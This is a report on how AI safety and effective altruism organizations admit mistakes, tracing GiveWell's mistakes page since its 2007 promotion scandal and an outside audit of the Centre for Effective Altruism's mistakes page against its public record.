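# Strategy retrospectives and mistakes pages published by AI safety organizations and labs

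## What counts as an organization admitting a mistake

Some AI safety organizations and AI companies publish accounts of their own mistakes on standing web pages, in strategy updates, in incident reports, and occasionally in announcements of new policies. One example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

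The sentence is blunt, but it does not clearly admit a mistake. A project can fail even if it was a good choice, and Soares was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly or the problem had been too hard. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee speaking expressly for themselves said that the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing but had still been "absolutely the right bet". To admit a mistake, an organization has to identify something it did or failed to do and say that it should have acted differently. *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, offers a similar test: whether the author could have done better by thinking better with the information available at the time.

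### Four forms

A mistakes page is a standing web page on which an organization lists its own errors and what it did about them. Many are modeled on the page kept by GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches global health charities and tells donors where to give. The main entries on GiveWell's page give the dates of the error, how GiveWell fell short, and when it posted its remedy. The form has spread through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Sentience Institute, a small research group that studies attitudes to animals and to AI, took the idea from GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Giving Green, which advises on climate charities, credits other EA organizations in general in *Our Mistakes* (2022). Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* gives almost word for word the same reasons for keeping such a page as the Centre for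 Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made*.

The length of a mistakes page is a poor guide to its value, because each organization decides what to leave off. GiveWell omits missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) focuses on errors that affected outsiders and says little about those that affected its staff. Sentience Institute lists nearly everything, including a TEDx talk whose title did badly in searches. Its 2019 entries include both trouble with an insurance policy and wrong figures for hens and fish in its published estimates of factory farming, so a reader who cares about the research has to separate the research errors from the administrative ones.

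A strategy retrospective, such as MIRI's 2020 post, is a dated statement in which an organization judges a past plan or research programme and says what it will do instead. A post-mortem explains what happened in a single incident, why it happened, and what the organization changed. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, has a definition page called *Postmortems and retrospectives* that treats both as any look back at what went well, what did not, and why. The distinction is useful because the two differ in how far an outsider can check them. An incident happens on a particular day, often to somebody who can give their own account of it, whereas an outsider has little evidence about a research plan that ran privately for three years except the word of the people who ran it.

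The last form, the policy reversal, is a change of rule or practice, whether or not the organization says the old one was wrong. A reversal alone is not an admission. A rule can change because a competitor acted, a law passed or the technology improved, and the organization can still maintain that the old rule was right for its time. LessWrong makes the same distinction between "updated beliefs", which are changes in someone's view of the world, and retrospectives, in which people evaluate their own choices.

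An organization can admit that it handled a decision badly without admitting that the decision was wrong. In July 2020, CEA announced that it expected to open applications for its Community Building Grants around January 2021. It then postponed the round and told group leaders nothing about the timetable until March. On its mistakes page, CEA defends the decision not to reopen the program but regrets not updating group leaders sooner.

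A passage in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, increased its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, attributes the increase to a change in circumstances: better AI models had made experimental safety work more tractable, so money and talent had become the bottleneck. He also briefly mentions a "slow start", which he had discussed the year before. Whether that is an admission depends on whether Coefficient Giving could have seen the opportunity sooner, which is unclear from the letter. Berger is plainer about himself, writing that people who expected very capable AI soon had been much more accurate than he had.

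### The organizations and what connects them

Eight organizations have enough of a public record to compare. GiveWell works on global health, not AI, but its mistakes page set the pattern for later ones. CEA runs conferences and the EA Forum and supports local EA groups. 80,000 Hours, which was once part of CEA, advises people on careers that do good. MIRI and Redwood Research do alignment research, and Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and builds tests of what models can do. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude.

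Most of them have a funder in common, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and had worked on AI safety since 2015.

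Seven of the eight organizations have received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. GiveWell gets support for its running costs, capped at 20 percent. Open Philanthropy recommended a $7.7 million grant to MIRI. The first four grants it described for Redwood Research, then new, totaled $9.4 million. 80,000 Hours received $6.6 million in general support in October 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* reproduces a grant record showing $3.4 million for CEA from November 2023. The largest item in Epoch AI's *Our funding* is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

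The seventh is OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and the grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who was then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant rested more on this partnership than on the funds. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quoted a New York Times report that Moskovitz was among the company's first investors. He and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit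 from it personally.

Researchers also move between these organizations. MIRI's 2020 post mentions that year's work by Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, who were both at MIRI at the time. Hubinger later joined Anthropic, and Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research.

This matters when reading an admission, because the funder who decides on the next grant may read the mistakes page, and the outsider who checks a company's account may depend on money from the same circle. In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate an incident involving its own AI agents. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Berger expects the next wave of such philanthropy to come from fortunes made in OpenAI and Anthropic shares. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies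 is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes pledges that point the same way, with Anthropic promising 5 percent of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders 80 percent of theirs. Epoch AI has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though it makes editorial independence one of its tests for taking on a partner.

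Staff of OpenAI, MIRI and Redwood Research each reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about their grant before it was published. They may have only corrected factual errors, but a reader who wants an outside view of one of these organizations has reason to ask how independent the page is.

### Judging candor

Candor here means how fully an admission states the error's size, duration, cause and victims, judged against what is known from other sources. Of the six questions that help to judge it, the two plainest are whether the organization names a specific error and whether it says how large the error was. CEA's page has both vague and specific entries. In one, CEA says that its communication with the organizers of regional conferences was "at times" slow or absent, which hardly anyone could dispute. In another, a staff member failed to check the admissions inbox for a 2021 conference, and CEA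 discovered this after 36 days, a week before the event. That entry is specific enough for an applicant to confirm or dispute.

An organization may also name no cause for a mistake, or name one that reflects poorly on nobody, such as a staff shortage. CEA often cites limited capacity, but it also traces the shortage to its own decision to run too many projects for its size. Naming that decision is more informative because somebody could have chosen differently.

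It also matters whether the organization volunteered the admission before outsiders exposed the error or made it after exposure, pressure or a legal demand. A prompted admission can be full and accurate, but it is weaker evidence about what the organization would disclose without outside scrutiny. The distinction is hard to apply when a page dates the error but not the entry, so GiveWell's habit of dating its responses helps a good deal.

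The remaining two questions are whether anyone outside the organization has checked the account and whether the organization keeps the record up to date. CEA advises readers to look at what it has produced rather than just take its word. GiveWell last revised its page in November 2025 and CEA in January 2024, while Sentience Institute lists no mistakes after 2022. An organization that adds nothing for several years is much more likely to have stopped recording its mistakes than to have stopped making them.

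### Judging cost

An organization can lose money, staff, reputation, legal position or freedom of action by admitting a mistake. These losses are separate from those caused by the mistake itself. Sentience Institute, for instance, was fined after trouble with its insurance. It would have paid the fine whether or not it told the public, and it probably lost nothing by admitting the mistake.

We therefore need to find out what an organization stood to lose by admitting a mistake, and whether it lost it. We can estimate the potential loss from who was likely to read the statement and what they could do about it. A charity with one dominant funder risks its next grant, a company under investigation risks handing evidence to the other side, and an organization that publishes a firm promise with its apology has less freedom to change course later. The actual loss is much harder to establish. Donors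 who do not renew seldom explain why, and the mistake may have driven them away rather than the admission. Some admissions will therefore seem to have done the organization no harm only because nobody recorded the loss.

A more candid admission is not always riskier for the organization. It can describe a trivial error in full and risk little, while even a vague statement about a grave error can bring a lawsuit. But there is more reason to believe an organization meant what it said if it had something real to lose and spoke before it had to.

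### Why an organization's statement differs from a person's

When a person admits a mistake, the same person has usually made it, writes the admission and bears the consequences. In an organization, these can be different people. MIRI's 2020 post appeared under the name of its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, but the words "largely failed" were a quotation from Soares. Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave the same news in the institute's own voice and described the failure as "less concrete progress than we expected". Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first would be likely to alarm a donor.

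An organization can also lose track of old mistakes without anyone meaning to hide them. CEA had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and it warns that its page may omit mistakes from its early years because none of its current staff worked there then.

Lawyers who review a draft may strike out a sentence that a plaintiff could quote, and executives may worry about donors or investors. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, which brings another kind of disclosure. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, remarks on the apocalyptic warnings about AI in the company's filing. Such warnings describe what may go wrong in the future, though they can sound like confessions, and they help protect a company against shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them. Admitting a past mistake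 tends to weaken that protection.

Finally, when an organization writes "we" in an official statement, it speaks for staff who may not agree with the statement. Some will think it too harsh on their work and others too soft, and those who leave can publish their own versions.

Individuals are not necessarily more candid than organizations, or more likely to suffer for it, because organizations have advantages too. An organization can survive an admission that would end one person's career, it can assign someone to keep the record current, and it may be able to use its files to correct a flattering memory. A person who speaks out after leaving may have less to lose than the colleagues who stayed, and may know only part of the story. Research on how audiences respond to apologies and corrections is relevant to the consequences of admitting a mistake. The most useful evidence about candor will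 come from events that both an organization and one of its own people have described, because readers can compare the two accounts and see what is missing from each.

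## GiveWell's mistakes page, kept since its 2007 scandal

Readers can make such a comparison for GiveWell, one of the earliest cases. On December 31, 2007, co-founder Holden Karnofsky apologized on GiveWell's blog for promoting the organization under false names. Six days later, its board published a statement. Within about two years, GiveWell had a public list of its shortcomings, which grew into its mistakes page.

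One reason to begin with a charity evaluator is the influence of its mistakes page. Another is that Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a GiveWell project called GiveWell Labs. When he set out five criteria for what GiveWell Labs would fund, Karnofsky wrote that a project might well fail, but that GiveWell had to be able to recognize the failure, discuss it publicly and learn from it.

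### The promotion scandal

GiveWell's two founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, were former hedge-fund analysts. In December 2007, as they were finishing their first round of grants, they tried to get the project noticed online. On Ask MetaFilter, a question-and-answer forum, Karnofsky asked where to donate under the name "geremiah", answered as "Holden0" with a link to GiveWell, and then used the "geremiah" account to mark that answer as the best. He also sent ten emails to bloggers under another staff member's name, writing as if he had no connection to GiveWell. These details come from GiveWell's own list of the promotion, which it calls complete. The list also includes 14 comments that the founders posted under their own names without clearly disclosing that they worked at GiveWell.

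MetaFilter's readers worked out that "geremiah" was Karnofsky, and he apologized the same day. Four days earlier, writing for GiveWell (2007), he had praised transparency and accused large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of "mind-blowing arrogance".

### Karnofsky's apology and the board's statement

In *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing, and I apologize*, Karnofsky (2007) described the fake question, two blog comments and the ten emails. He said he had wanted his comments to be judged on their merits and not dismissed as plugs. He also mentioned being short of sleep and asked readers to remember their own lapses.

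Karnofsky made the admission after being prompted, and readers soon found gaps in it. He wrote that the emails came from a "handle" that did not identify him, but a commenter pointed out that he had used a colleague's account, which is much worse. Several others objected that he had disparaged competing charities while posing as a bystander, which the apology did not mention. In the comments, Karnofsky also confessed to a post on the website Lifehacker and said that he and Hassenfeld had otherwise used their own names. This was untrue of both men. Hassenfeld posted a plug under his girlfriend's name that same day, and a reader later found a disguised comment on the Wall Street Journal's site that Karnofsky could not remember writing but recognized as his.

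Lucy Bernholz, a member of GiveWell's board, asked readers of her own blog for advice on what the board should do. *What would you do?* (Bernholz, 2008) gave two options, closing GiveWell or repairing it. Many people who replied told her to fire Karnofsky, while a few thought the outrage was excessive.

In a statement published on January 6, GiveWell's board called the misrepresentation "indefensible" and offered no excuse for it (GiveWell, 2008). The board removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, kept him on as a program officer, and fined him. It also promised a rule requiring staff and directors to disclose their affiliation, and offered refunds to everyone who had donated since December 1.

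The board's statement was much more severe than Karnofsky's post, but it contained far less about what he had done. The directors described no particular comment or email. They did not apologize to the charities he had disparaged, and at first they did not reveal the size of the fine, which commenters on a blog about transparency quickly noticed. Two directors who knew Karnofsky well added a note defending his character. In the note, they disclosed that he had tried to make amends by offering money, which they also called improper. He had not mentioned the offer in his apology.

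According to GiveWell's *Updated* (2008), a notice on its blog, Hassenfeld told the board about the post under his girlfriend's name on Monday, January 7, the day after the statement appeared. The board fined him $5,000. In an FAQ, GiveWell said that Karnofsky's fine was also $5,000 and that half of the combined $10,000 would pay for his own professional development. GiveWell also published a recording of the board meeting. On *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2008), a page named after GiveWell's legal entity, the board explained that it had cut the discussion of staff performance "on the advice of counsel".

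Karnofsky explained the motive and gave some of the facts, and the board gave its judgment and the penalty, but neither account was complete. The fullest record is the list that GiveWell later compiled with help from hostile readers.

GiveWell lost some goodwill among funders over the episode, though mostly because of the deception and not because it admitted it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Should Donors Still Support GiveWell?* (2008) reported that an official of the Hewlett Foundation, a potential funder, had said the foundation would "wait and see". Karnofsky had been demoted, but by late 2010 he was introducing himself as co-executive director. Hassenfeld is now GiveWell's chief executive.

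### How the page works

GiveWell says its mistakes page covers errors that could affect how people see its work and its reliability. It has tried to choose errors that were preventable, may have affected its decisions, and taught it something. It has tried especially hard to include mistakes that might lead donors to reconsider giving. That last test is unusually demanding, since it selects for the information a charity would most like to keep quiet. The requirement that a mistake led to "meaningful changes" instead limits disclosure, because it excludes errors from which GiveWell learned nothing.

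The page has 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones. The main entries have two headings, "How we fell short" and "How we addressed our mistake". GiveWell puts these headings in the present tense for problems it has not solved. A typical small entry concerns a refund in April 2022. Someone pretending to be a donor asked for a cryptocurrency gift back, and GiveWell lost $4,600 when new staff made an exception to its no-refunds policy. It blames its training materials, which did not mention this kind of fraud although former staff had encountered it.

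GiveWell's line between major and smaller issues is harder to follow. It lists as a major issue that in July 2020 it uploaded scrambled email addresses of some of its donors to Facebook to find similar people, and deleted the resulting audience 18 days later. The smaller issues include its assumption, based on trials about 30 years old, that only 5 percent of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get a mosquito net from somewhere other than the campaigns it funded. More recent evidence put the figure for children under three at perhaps 25 to 50 percent, and correcting it could lower the program's estimated cost-effectiveness by 15 to 30 percent. A donor who wants to know what a gift achieves would surely care more about this error than about the Facebook upload.

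### What GiveWell added, reworded and dropped

GiveWell keeps four older versions of the page online, so an outsider can see how the record has changed.

| Version | Major issues | Smaller issues | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | 32 | 2007 scandal at the top |
| March 2019 | 9 | 25 | 17 entries dropped, 7 added |
| April 2024 | 11 | 29 | 6 entries added |
| December 2024 | 11 | 32 | 3 entries added after an internal review |
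| November 2025 | 11 | 32 | No new entries; inclusion rule and posting dates added |

The page changed most between 2015 and 2019. In 2015 GiveWell described it as a log of mistakes, strategies it should have planned differently, and lessons. By 2019, 17 entries were no longer on the page. Most were about GiveWell's own efficiency, such as website outages, hiring too early, and time spent managing volunteers, and would not meet the rule GiveWell now prints at the top of the page.

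At least two of the removed entries might still meet the page's standard for inclusion. In 2007 GiveWell told charities that it would award grants by December, but it did not pay two of the five until March 2008. It also used open-ended grant applications that charities found very burdensome for the size of the grants. Outsiders bore some of the harm in both cases. Both entries are still in the 2015 version of the page, but readers would have to know to look there.

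Some of the rewording is more candid than the original. In 2015 GiveWell conceded that the founders had not adequately disclosed their identities in 2007, "though we did use our real first names". By 2019 GiveWell had replaced that excuse with an admission that the founders had withheld their surnames and their connection to the organization. The entry has also moved from first to tenth of the 11 major issues, because GiveWell now lists recent problems first. A reader still has to follow a link to learn that Karnofsky lost his post, that he wrote in a colleague's name, or that outsiders discovered all this. GiveWell still cites the published audio as part of its response without mentioning the cut.

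GiveWell's entry on staff diversity became more candid about its hiring but less candid about how long the problem lasted. In 2019 GiveWell said only that its staff was not as diverse as it would like, and dated the problem "Ongoing". By April 2024 it said that it had not made diversity a priority in hiring, but it had redated the failure to 2007 to 2014, "with ongoing work to improve". GiveWell has since removed those last words from the title, although the text still describes diversity as an area to improve.

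### The research that GiveWell did not publish

The first major issue on the page is a failure to publish research, which began in 2016 and GiveWell still lists as ongoing. That year GiveWell started reviewing the evidence on many health and poverty programs to decide which to examine more closely. Most of the reviews stayed in internal documents because staff had not taken the time to make them publishable. GiveWell calls this "a substantial failure to be transparent". It does not think publishing the reviews would have changed its recommendations, but concedes that formally writing up research has sometimes changed its conclusions.

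The March 2019 version of the page preserves what GiveWell promised in December 2018. By then it had published about ten interim reports from this work. It attributed its publishing backlog to adding staff to do research without adding staff to publish it. It planned to build a larger team and expected this to let it publish the backlog, but warned that the work would take time.

The current page has a different passage under the label "posted December 2018". In it, GiveWell plans to make progress in 2020 and says its researchers have set aside time for publishing. Those sentences are not in the March 2019 version, so GiveWell must have written them later and misdated them. Somebody probably made the mistake while adding dates to old entries. But readers of the current page can no longer see the original promise to clear the backlog or the cause GiveWell first gave, and they can discover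 the change only from the archived copy.

In September 2023, GiveWell admitted that it had posted no progress report in 2020. The update was otherwise fairly positive. GiveWell now expected to publish a page on every grant it recommended, and since 2022 it had set itself deadlines. Pages on grants to its top charities usually appeared within three months.

The backlog in the 2019 entry also included conversations with charities and preliminary evaluations of their applications. GiveWell later moved these to a separate entry and decided not to publish them, because they were out of date and the charities would have had to spend time reviewing them.

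The November 2025 update is the most specific. GiveWell had published 50 grant pages between February and September of that year, more than in all of 2024, but was still "significantly short" of its target. Twenty-two pages remained unpublished after three months, and 8 of those were for grants it had approved more than six months earlier. To speed up publication, GiveWell made team leaders responsible for the delays and required researchers to have a draft page ready when they asked for a grant's approval.

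These figures are useful because GiveWell didn't have to publish them and they reflect poorly on it. Outsiders can check them only in part, because GiveWell announces new grant pages on a public mailing list, but the list doesn't show which pages have yet to appear. For instance, the list shows that a grant made in April 2025 got its page on August 14, at least three and a half months later.

Another limitation of the 2025 figures is that they mostly measure how quickly GiveWell publishes grant pages, while the problem it raised in 2018 concerned reviews of programs. GiveWell publishes much more than it used to, including 11 reports on programs or research questions in those eight months, but it does not say how many of the reviews begun in 2016 are still private.

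### Whether the page is a display

Critics have doubted GiveWell's motive for the page almost from the start. *Giving is believing*, a post from around 2009 on the development economics blog Aid Thoughts, complained that GiveWell's openness sometimes amounted to public self-flagellation and voiced a suspicion that it was airing its faults for publicity. In *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?*, a 2011 discussion on MetaFilter, where the scandal had broken, one reader suspected GiveWell of burying the real offense under trivial ones. Another replied that the listed mistakes were significant, citing the burdensome grant process, which outsiders had long criticized. GiveWell later dropped that entry, among others.

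There is something to the suspicion of display. In a 2010 post GiveWell advised charities that the simplest way to improve their rating was to disclose a failure, and said that Doctors Without Borders had earned a star by publishing a report on a program that failed. An organization that rewards others for confessing can reasonably expect its own supporters to do the same. (GiveWell abandoned the star ratings later that year and put them on its mistakes page.)

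But much of the page is bad publicity for GiveWell. In late 2021 GiveWell predicted that it would be raising $1 billion a year by 2025, which it now calls a massive overestimate. GiveWell (2025) put its expected grants for 2025 at around $350 million. GiveWell also admits that it forecast $110 million in funds left over from 2021, when only $18 million was available for new grants at the end of that year, and that publicizing the forecast probably reduced donations. In 2023 its staff looked for flaws in its analyses of its four top charities, an exercise known as red teaming, and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports GiveWell's estimate that these problems could lead it to add $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 and cut a similar amount, out of about $325 million.

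GiveWell's omissions from the page are a better ground for criticism than its motives. In 2009 its top-ranked charity was VillageReach, which works on health systems in Africa. GiveWell (2012) later published a log of questions it should have asked about VillageReach, and blamed inexperience and a less thorough process. No entry title in any version of the mistakes page mentions the charity. The page also has no entry for an error in the impact estimates of *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, a review of past grants. GiveWell found that error twelve days after publication and corrected it in a note on the post. GiveWell says it does not list every small research error, which may cover the error in the lookbacks post but hardly covers VillageReach.

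In May 2026, the page was still dated November 2025, a short gap given that some organizations have stopped maintaining such pages altogether. GiveWell had separately scored its progress on each problem from the red teaming in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025). It gave itself 7 out of 10 for its handling of the uncertainty about vitamin A supplements, while acknowledging that it had not yet significantly reduced that uncertainty.

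## The Centre for Effective Altruism's mistakes page and the outsider who checked it

In 2022 an anonymous outside critic checked the mistakes page of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) against the organization's public record, comparing what CEA had promised with what it then did on each project. This account gives readers a way to judge CEA's page besides comparing its old versions, which is mostly what they have to rely on for GiveWell's page.

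### What CEA put on the page

CEA says it keeps the page to acknowledge how its mistakes affected other people, to tell them about problems they may have noticed, and to let them judge whether its remedies are adequate. Besides the gaps for its early years and its own staff, CEA says the page does not include every way in which its projects were "inefficient or suboptimal". It also says the page covers the pledge organization Giving What We Can and the donation platform EA Funds only for 2016 to 2020, when CEA ran them.

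Before the individual entries, CEA describes two "underlying problems". One is that it ran too many projects between 2016 and 2020. At the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and ten sizable projects, including two conference series, the EA Forum and two grant programs. CEA admits that this led to poor execution, and that claiming so much work may have deterred people who would have done it better. The other is the rapid turnover of its chief executives, which led to repeated changes of plan. CEA now thinks its board gave the chief executives too little guidance.

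Some of the entries are severe. In 2016 CEA committed to a large EA Global, its main conference, then had trouble with its email system and sold few tickets. To fill the event, it sent out fake deadlines and emails "from" people who had not checked the text. CEA now calls these messages "dishonest" and notes that the staff involved have left. It describes the effect more mildly, saying some people found its efforts "overly pushy". The critic collected much stronger reactions from the time. One person reported getting up to three invitations a day in the final month, and another had gone from trusting nearly everyone at CEA to distrusting nearly everyone there.

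Another entry concerns the second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, which CEA published in 2018. The book covered risks from AI far more than any other cause, and said little about why many people in the movement work on global health or animal welfare. CEA says the book ostensibly represented the whole movement but reflected the views of some of CEA's own staff. CEA lists four similar failures alongside it, including a reading list on the movement's main website that omitted global poverty for more than three years, although poverty was then the most popular cause among members.

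CEA does not mention that the handbook was produced by Max Dalton, who became its executive director in 2019. After readers complained, Dalton announced that he would add several articles, which apparently never appeared. In a December 2019 EA Forum comment, he wrote that CEA had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and it is one reason many people in the movement work on AI risk. On the mistakes page, CEA says only that it should have been clearer about which projects were meant to be representative. "Underhand" implies that CEA had done more than communicate badly, but Dalton used the word in a comment thread that few people would ever find.

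### An audit from public documents

The critic's report, *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, appeared in September 2022 as an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It covers eight areas of CEA's work, from the oldest to the newest, with some background and a list of problems for each. The author used almost only public material, mainly posts and comments on the EA Forum and CEA's own website, to find things CEA had announced, such as a budget, an opening date or an evaluation, and then looked for the outcome. Where CEA's mistakes page covered the same problem, the author often quoted CEA's description so that readers could compare the two.

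The most striking result is that CEA granted about $2 million of the roughly $6 million it had said it intended to grant. The money was for EA Grants, which funded individuals and small projects, and Community Building Grants, which mainly paid the organizers of local groups. For 2018 CEA announced a budget of about $2.6 million for EA Grants, but that year's main round gave out about $850,000. For 2019 it announced $3.7 million for the two programs together. Community Building Grants then paid out about $875,000, and EA Grants less than $200,000 in 2019 and early 2020. According to the auditor, CEA had never publicly discussed the shortfall in EA Grants until the auditor raised it.

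CEA attributed its underspending to a shortage of staff. A shortage of good projects would have been a sound reason to spend less, but CEA did not give that as the explanation. In its 2018 announcement of a new round, *EA Grants applications are now open*, CEA said that the first round had taken about 800 hours of staff time. It had planned another for early 2018, but realized that it could not process the applications and put its staff on other work. The head of EA Grants had said at the time that he was not taking the 2018 budget figure too seriously, but people made decisions on the assumption that the money was available. The auditor mentions accounts of donors who took the lack of an EA Grant as a sign that a project was not worth funding, even though the program was open only to people who had been referred.

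The audit has limits, most of which its author acknowledges. The author was looking for problems and did not try to weigh them against CEA's successes. Without access to internal data or private conversations, the author could not see evaluations that CEA had done but not published. The audit does not count the problems missing from the mistakes page, so its conclusion that CEA "generally understates the number, degree, and duration" of its mistakes is a judgment based on many examples. Readers also cannot tell what stake the anonymous author had, beyond having donated through EA Funds and complained to CEA before.

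Staff at CEA, Giving What We Can and EA Funds all reviewed drafts without knowing who had written them. Dalton confirmed in the comments that CEA had been able to check the facts, and said he had nothing substantive to add about what had happened. The author wrote that most of the problems predated the management that took over in 2019 and that things had improved a lot since. The contest, which CEA supported, awarded the audit a second prize of $5,000.

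### Three entries beside the record

CEA's mistakes page lists only one missed opening date for the Community Building Grants program, the January 2021 round, which CEA postponed without telling group leaders. The auditor found that this was one of a series. In November 2018 CEA announced a round for the summer of 2019. In October 2019 it acknowledged missing that date and said it would now accept applications at any time. It stopped doing so in August 2020, missed the January date, and in March 2021 promised an update by June. In May it restricted the program to certain cities and universities. Meanwhile, it repeatedly postponed a review of the program's impact, from early 2019 to August, then to the end of the year, and then beyond the end of 2020. Group leaders had been unable to plan for two and a half years, though somebody who read only the mistakes page would think that CEA had left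 them uninformed for a few months.

The entry on EA Grants once had the same flaw. CEA originally admitted to one over-optimistic forecast, from February 2018, and said it had not publicly updated that forecast. The auditor found at least four later updates, most of them also too optimistic. In April CEA planned to reopen the program by the end of June. In August it was still describing a budget of £2 million and year-round applications, a month before it opened a much smaller round with a cap on applications. Nobody worked on EA Grants full time throughout this period, and CEA did not start looking for someone until July. Running too many projects explains why the program had no staff, but it does not really explain why CEA kept announcing plans it had no staff to carry out, which the auditor found baffling. After the auditor pointed out the error, CEA rewrote the entry to say that its forecasts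 were over-optimistic "several times during 2018".

CEA had already published a better account of EA Grants than the one on its mistakes page. Nicole Ross, whom it hired in December 2018 to run the program, described the program's failures on the EA Forum in November 2019. Staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without recording them, so CEA could not easily tell whom it owed money or an answer (Ross, 2019). Ross first wrote that payments had been delayed by up to six months, then added a correction after learning that someone had waited about a year. She also apologized on CEA's behalf to the people the program had hurt. On the mistakes page, CEA links to Ross's post and says that some people waited "an inordinately long time", but it gives no figure and does not apologize.

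Ross's list of problems also left out the gap between what CEA had said it would grant and what it granted, until a commenter brought it up. She promised to publish a write-up of the grants she had evaluated, but the auditor found no sign that she ever did. CEA now concedes on its page that it repeatedly committed to a public assessment of these grants and never produced one.

The most serious of the three entries is about the Pareto Fellowship, which two CEA employees ran in the summer of 2016 for promising students and people early in their careers. CEA says that its leaders did not supervise the program closely enough and that some applicants found the interviews unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable. Leverage Research, a separate group that experimented with psychological techniques, and its sister organization provided the location and much of the teaching. CEA also says that a staff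 member leading the program appeared to plan a romantic relationship with one of the fellows. It calls this "unwise" but says it knows of no resulting harm.

The audit contains details that make this look worse. One applicant recalled that the interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching them a psychological technique and making them try it on the call. A former fellow said that some participants, and maybe most, did not know Leverage was involved until they arrived and found they would be living in its house. The staff member lived there too, so a fellow who felt uncomfortable probably had nowhere else to stay. CEA's page still does not mention the shared house.

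CEA was also slow to admit these mistakes. Applicants described the interviews on the EA Forum in the summer of 2018, and CEA added them to its page in 2020. It added Leverage's role and the planned relationship in January 2022, some months after a former fellow had written about the program on LessWrong and a reader had asked why the page did not mention Leverage. Other people prompted these additions, but readers can't tell that from the page, because it gives the dates of the mistakes and not the dates when CEA added them.

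CEA had also promised a "detailed review" of the fellowship. It now says that it was wrong both to make this promise and to break it, and that a review would no longer be worth the effort. Without that review, the remaining dispute is hard to settle. Kerry Vaughan, who led the team that conceived the program, agreed in the comments on the audit that the interviews had been badly handled, but denied that the fellowship itself was "culty" and said that the participants' evaluations had been quite positive. He said he could not release them because they belonged to CEA. Vaughan was working for Leverage by then, and the auditor doubted that fellows would have felt free to criticize the program unless they were sure of their anonymity. Vaughan also corrected the auditor by noting that he had not been in charge of the program the whole time.

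### Whether a partial page misleads

In each of these cases, CEA had admitted the kind of mistake it made but understated its extent. The auditor concluded that CEA should either publish an accurate page or have none, and that the existing one had been "worse than nothing". The argument is that a list of mistakes makes an organization look open even when the list is inaccurate. Readers who see a long, apparently frank list tend to assume it includes the worst mistakes, and are less inclined to look further.

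Dalton called the audit a public service but disagreed, arguing that a page that was "at least relatively complete" was better than no page. By then CEA had added many of the problems the auditor had found, including older ones that current staff had not known about, so at least some of the omissions came from ignorance rather than reluctance. CEA had left out others on purpose because it considered them suboptimal decisions rather than mistakes. Dalton also said that some of the problems with EA Funds had been solved and then returned after CEA gave up control of it, which put them outside the page's scope.

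One change we can still trace concerns Giving What We Can, which merged with CEA in 2016. The auditor had complained that CEA admitted to neglecting it after the merger but mentioned only minor consequences, such as a signup form that was broken for two weeks. A 2018 estimate suggested that the neglect had slowed membership growth by 25 to 70 percent. CEA now says on its page that the neglect probably slowed the growth of both pledges and donations, but it gives no figure. Giving What We Can has a version of the passage on its own page, still without that admission. It has been more exact about a later error of its own. It misreported a recurring donation for years, which put its public total off by $96 million.

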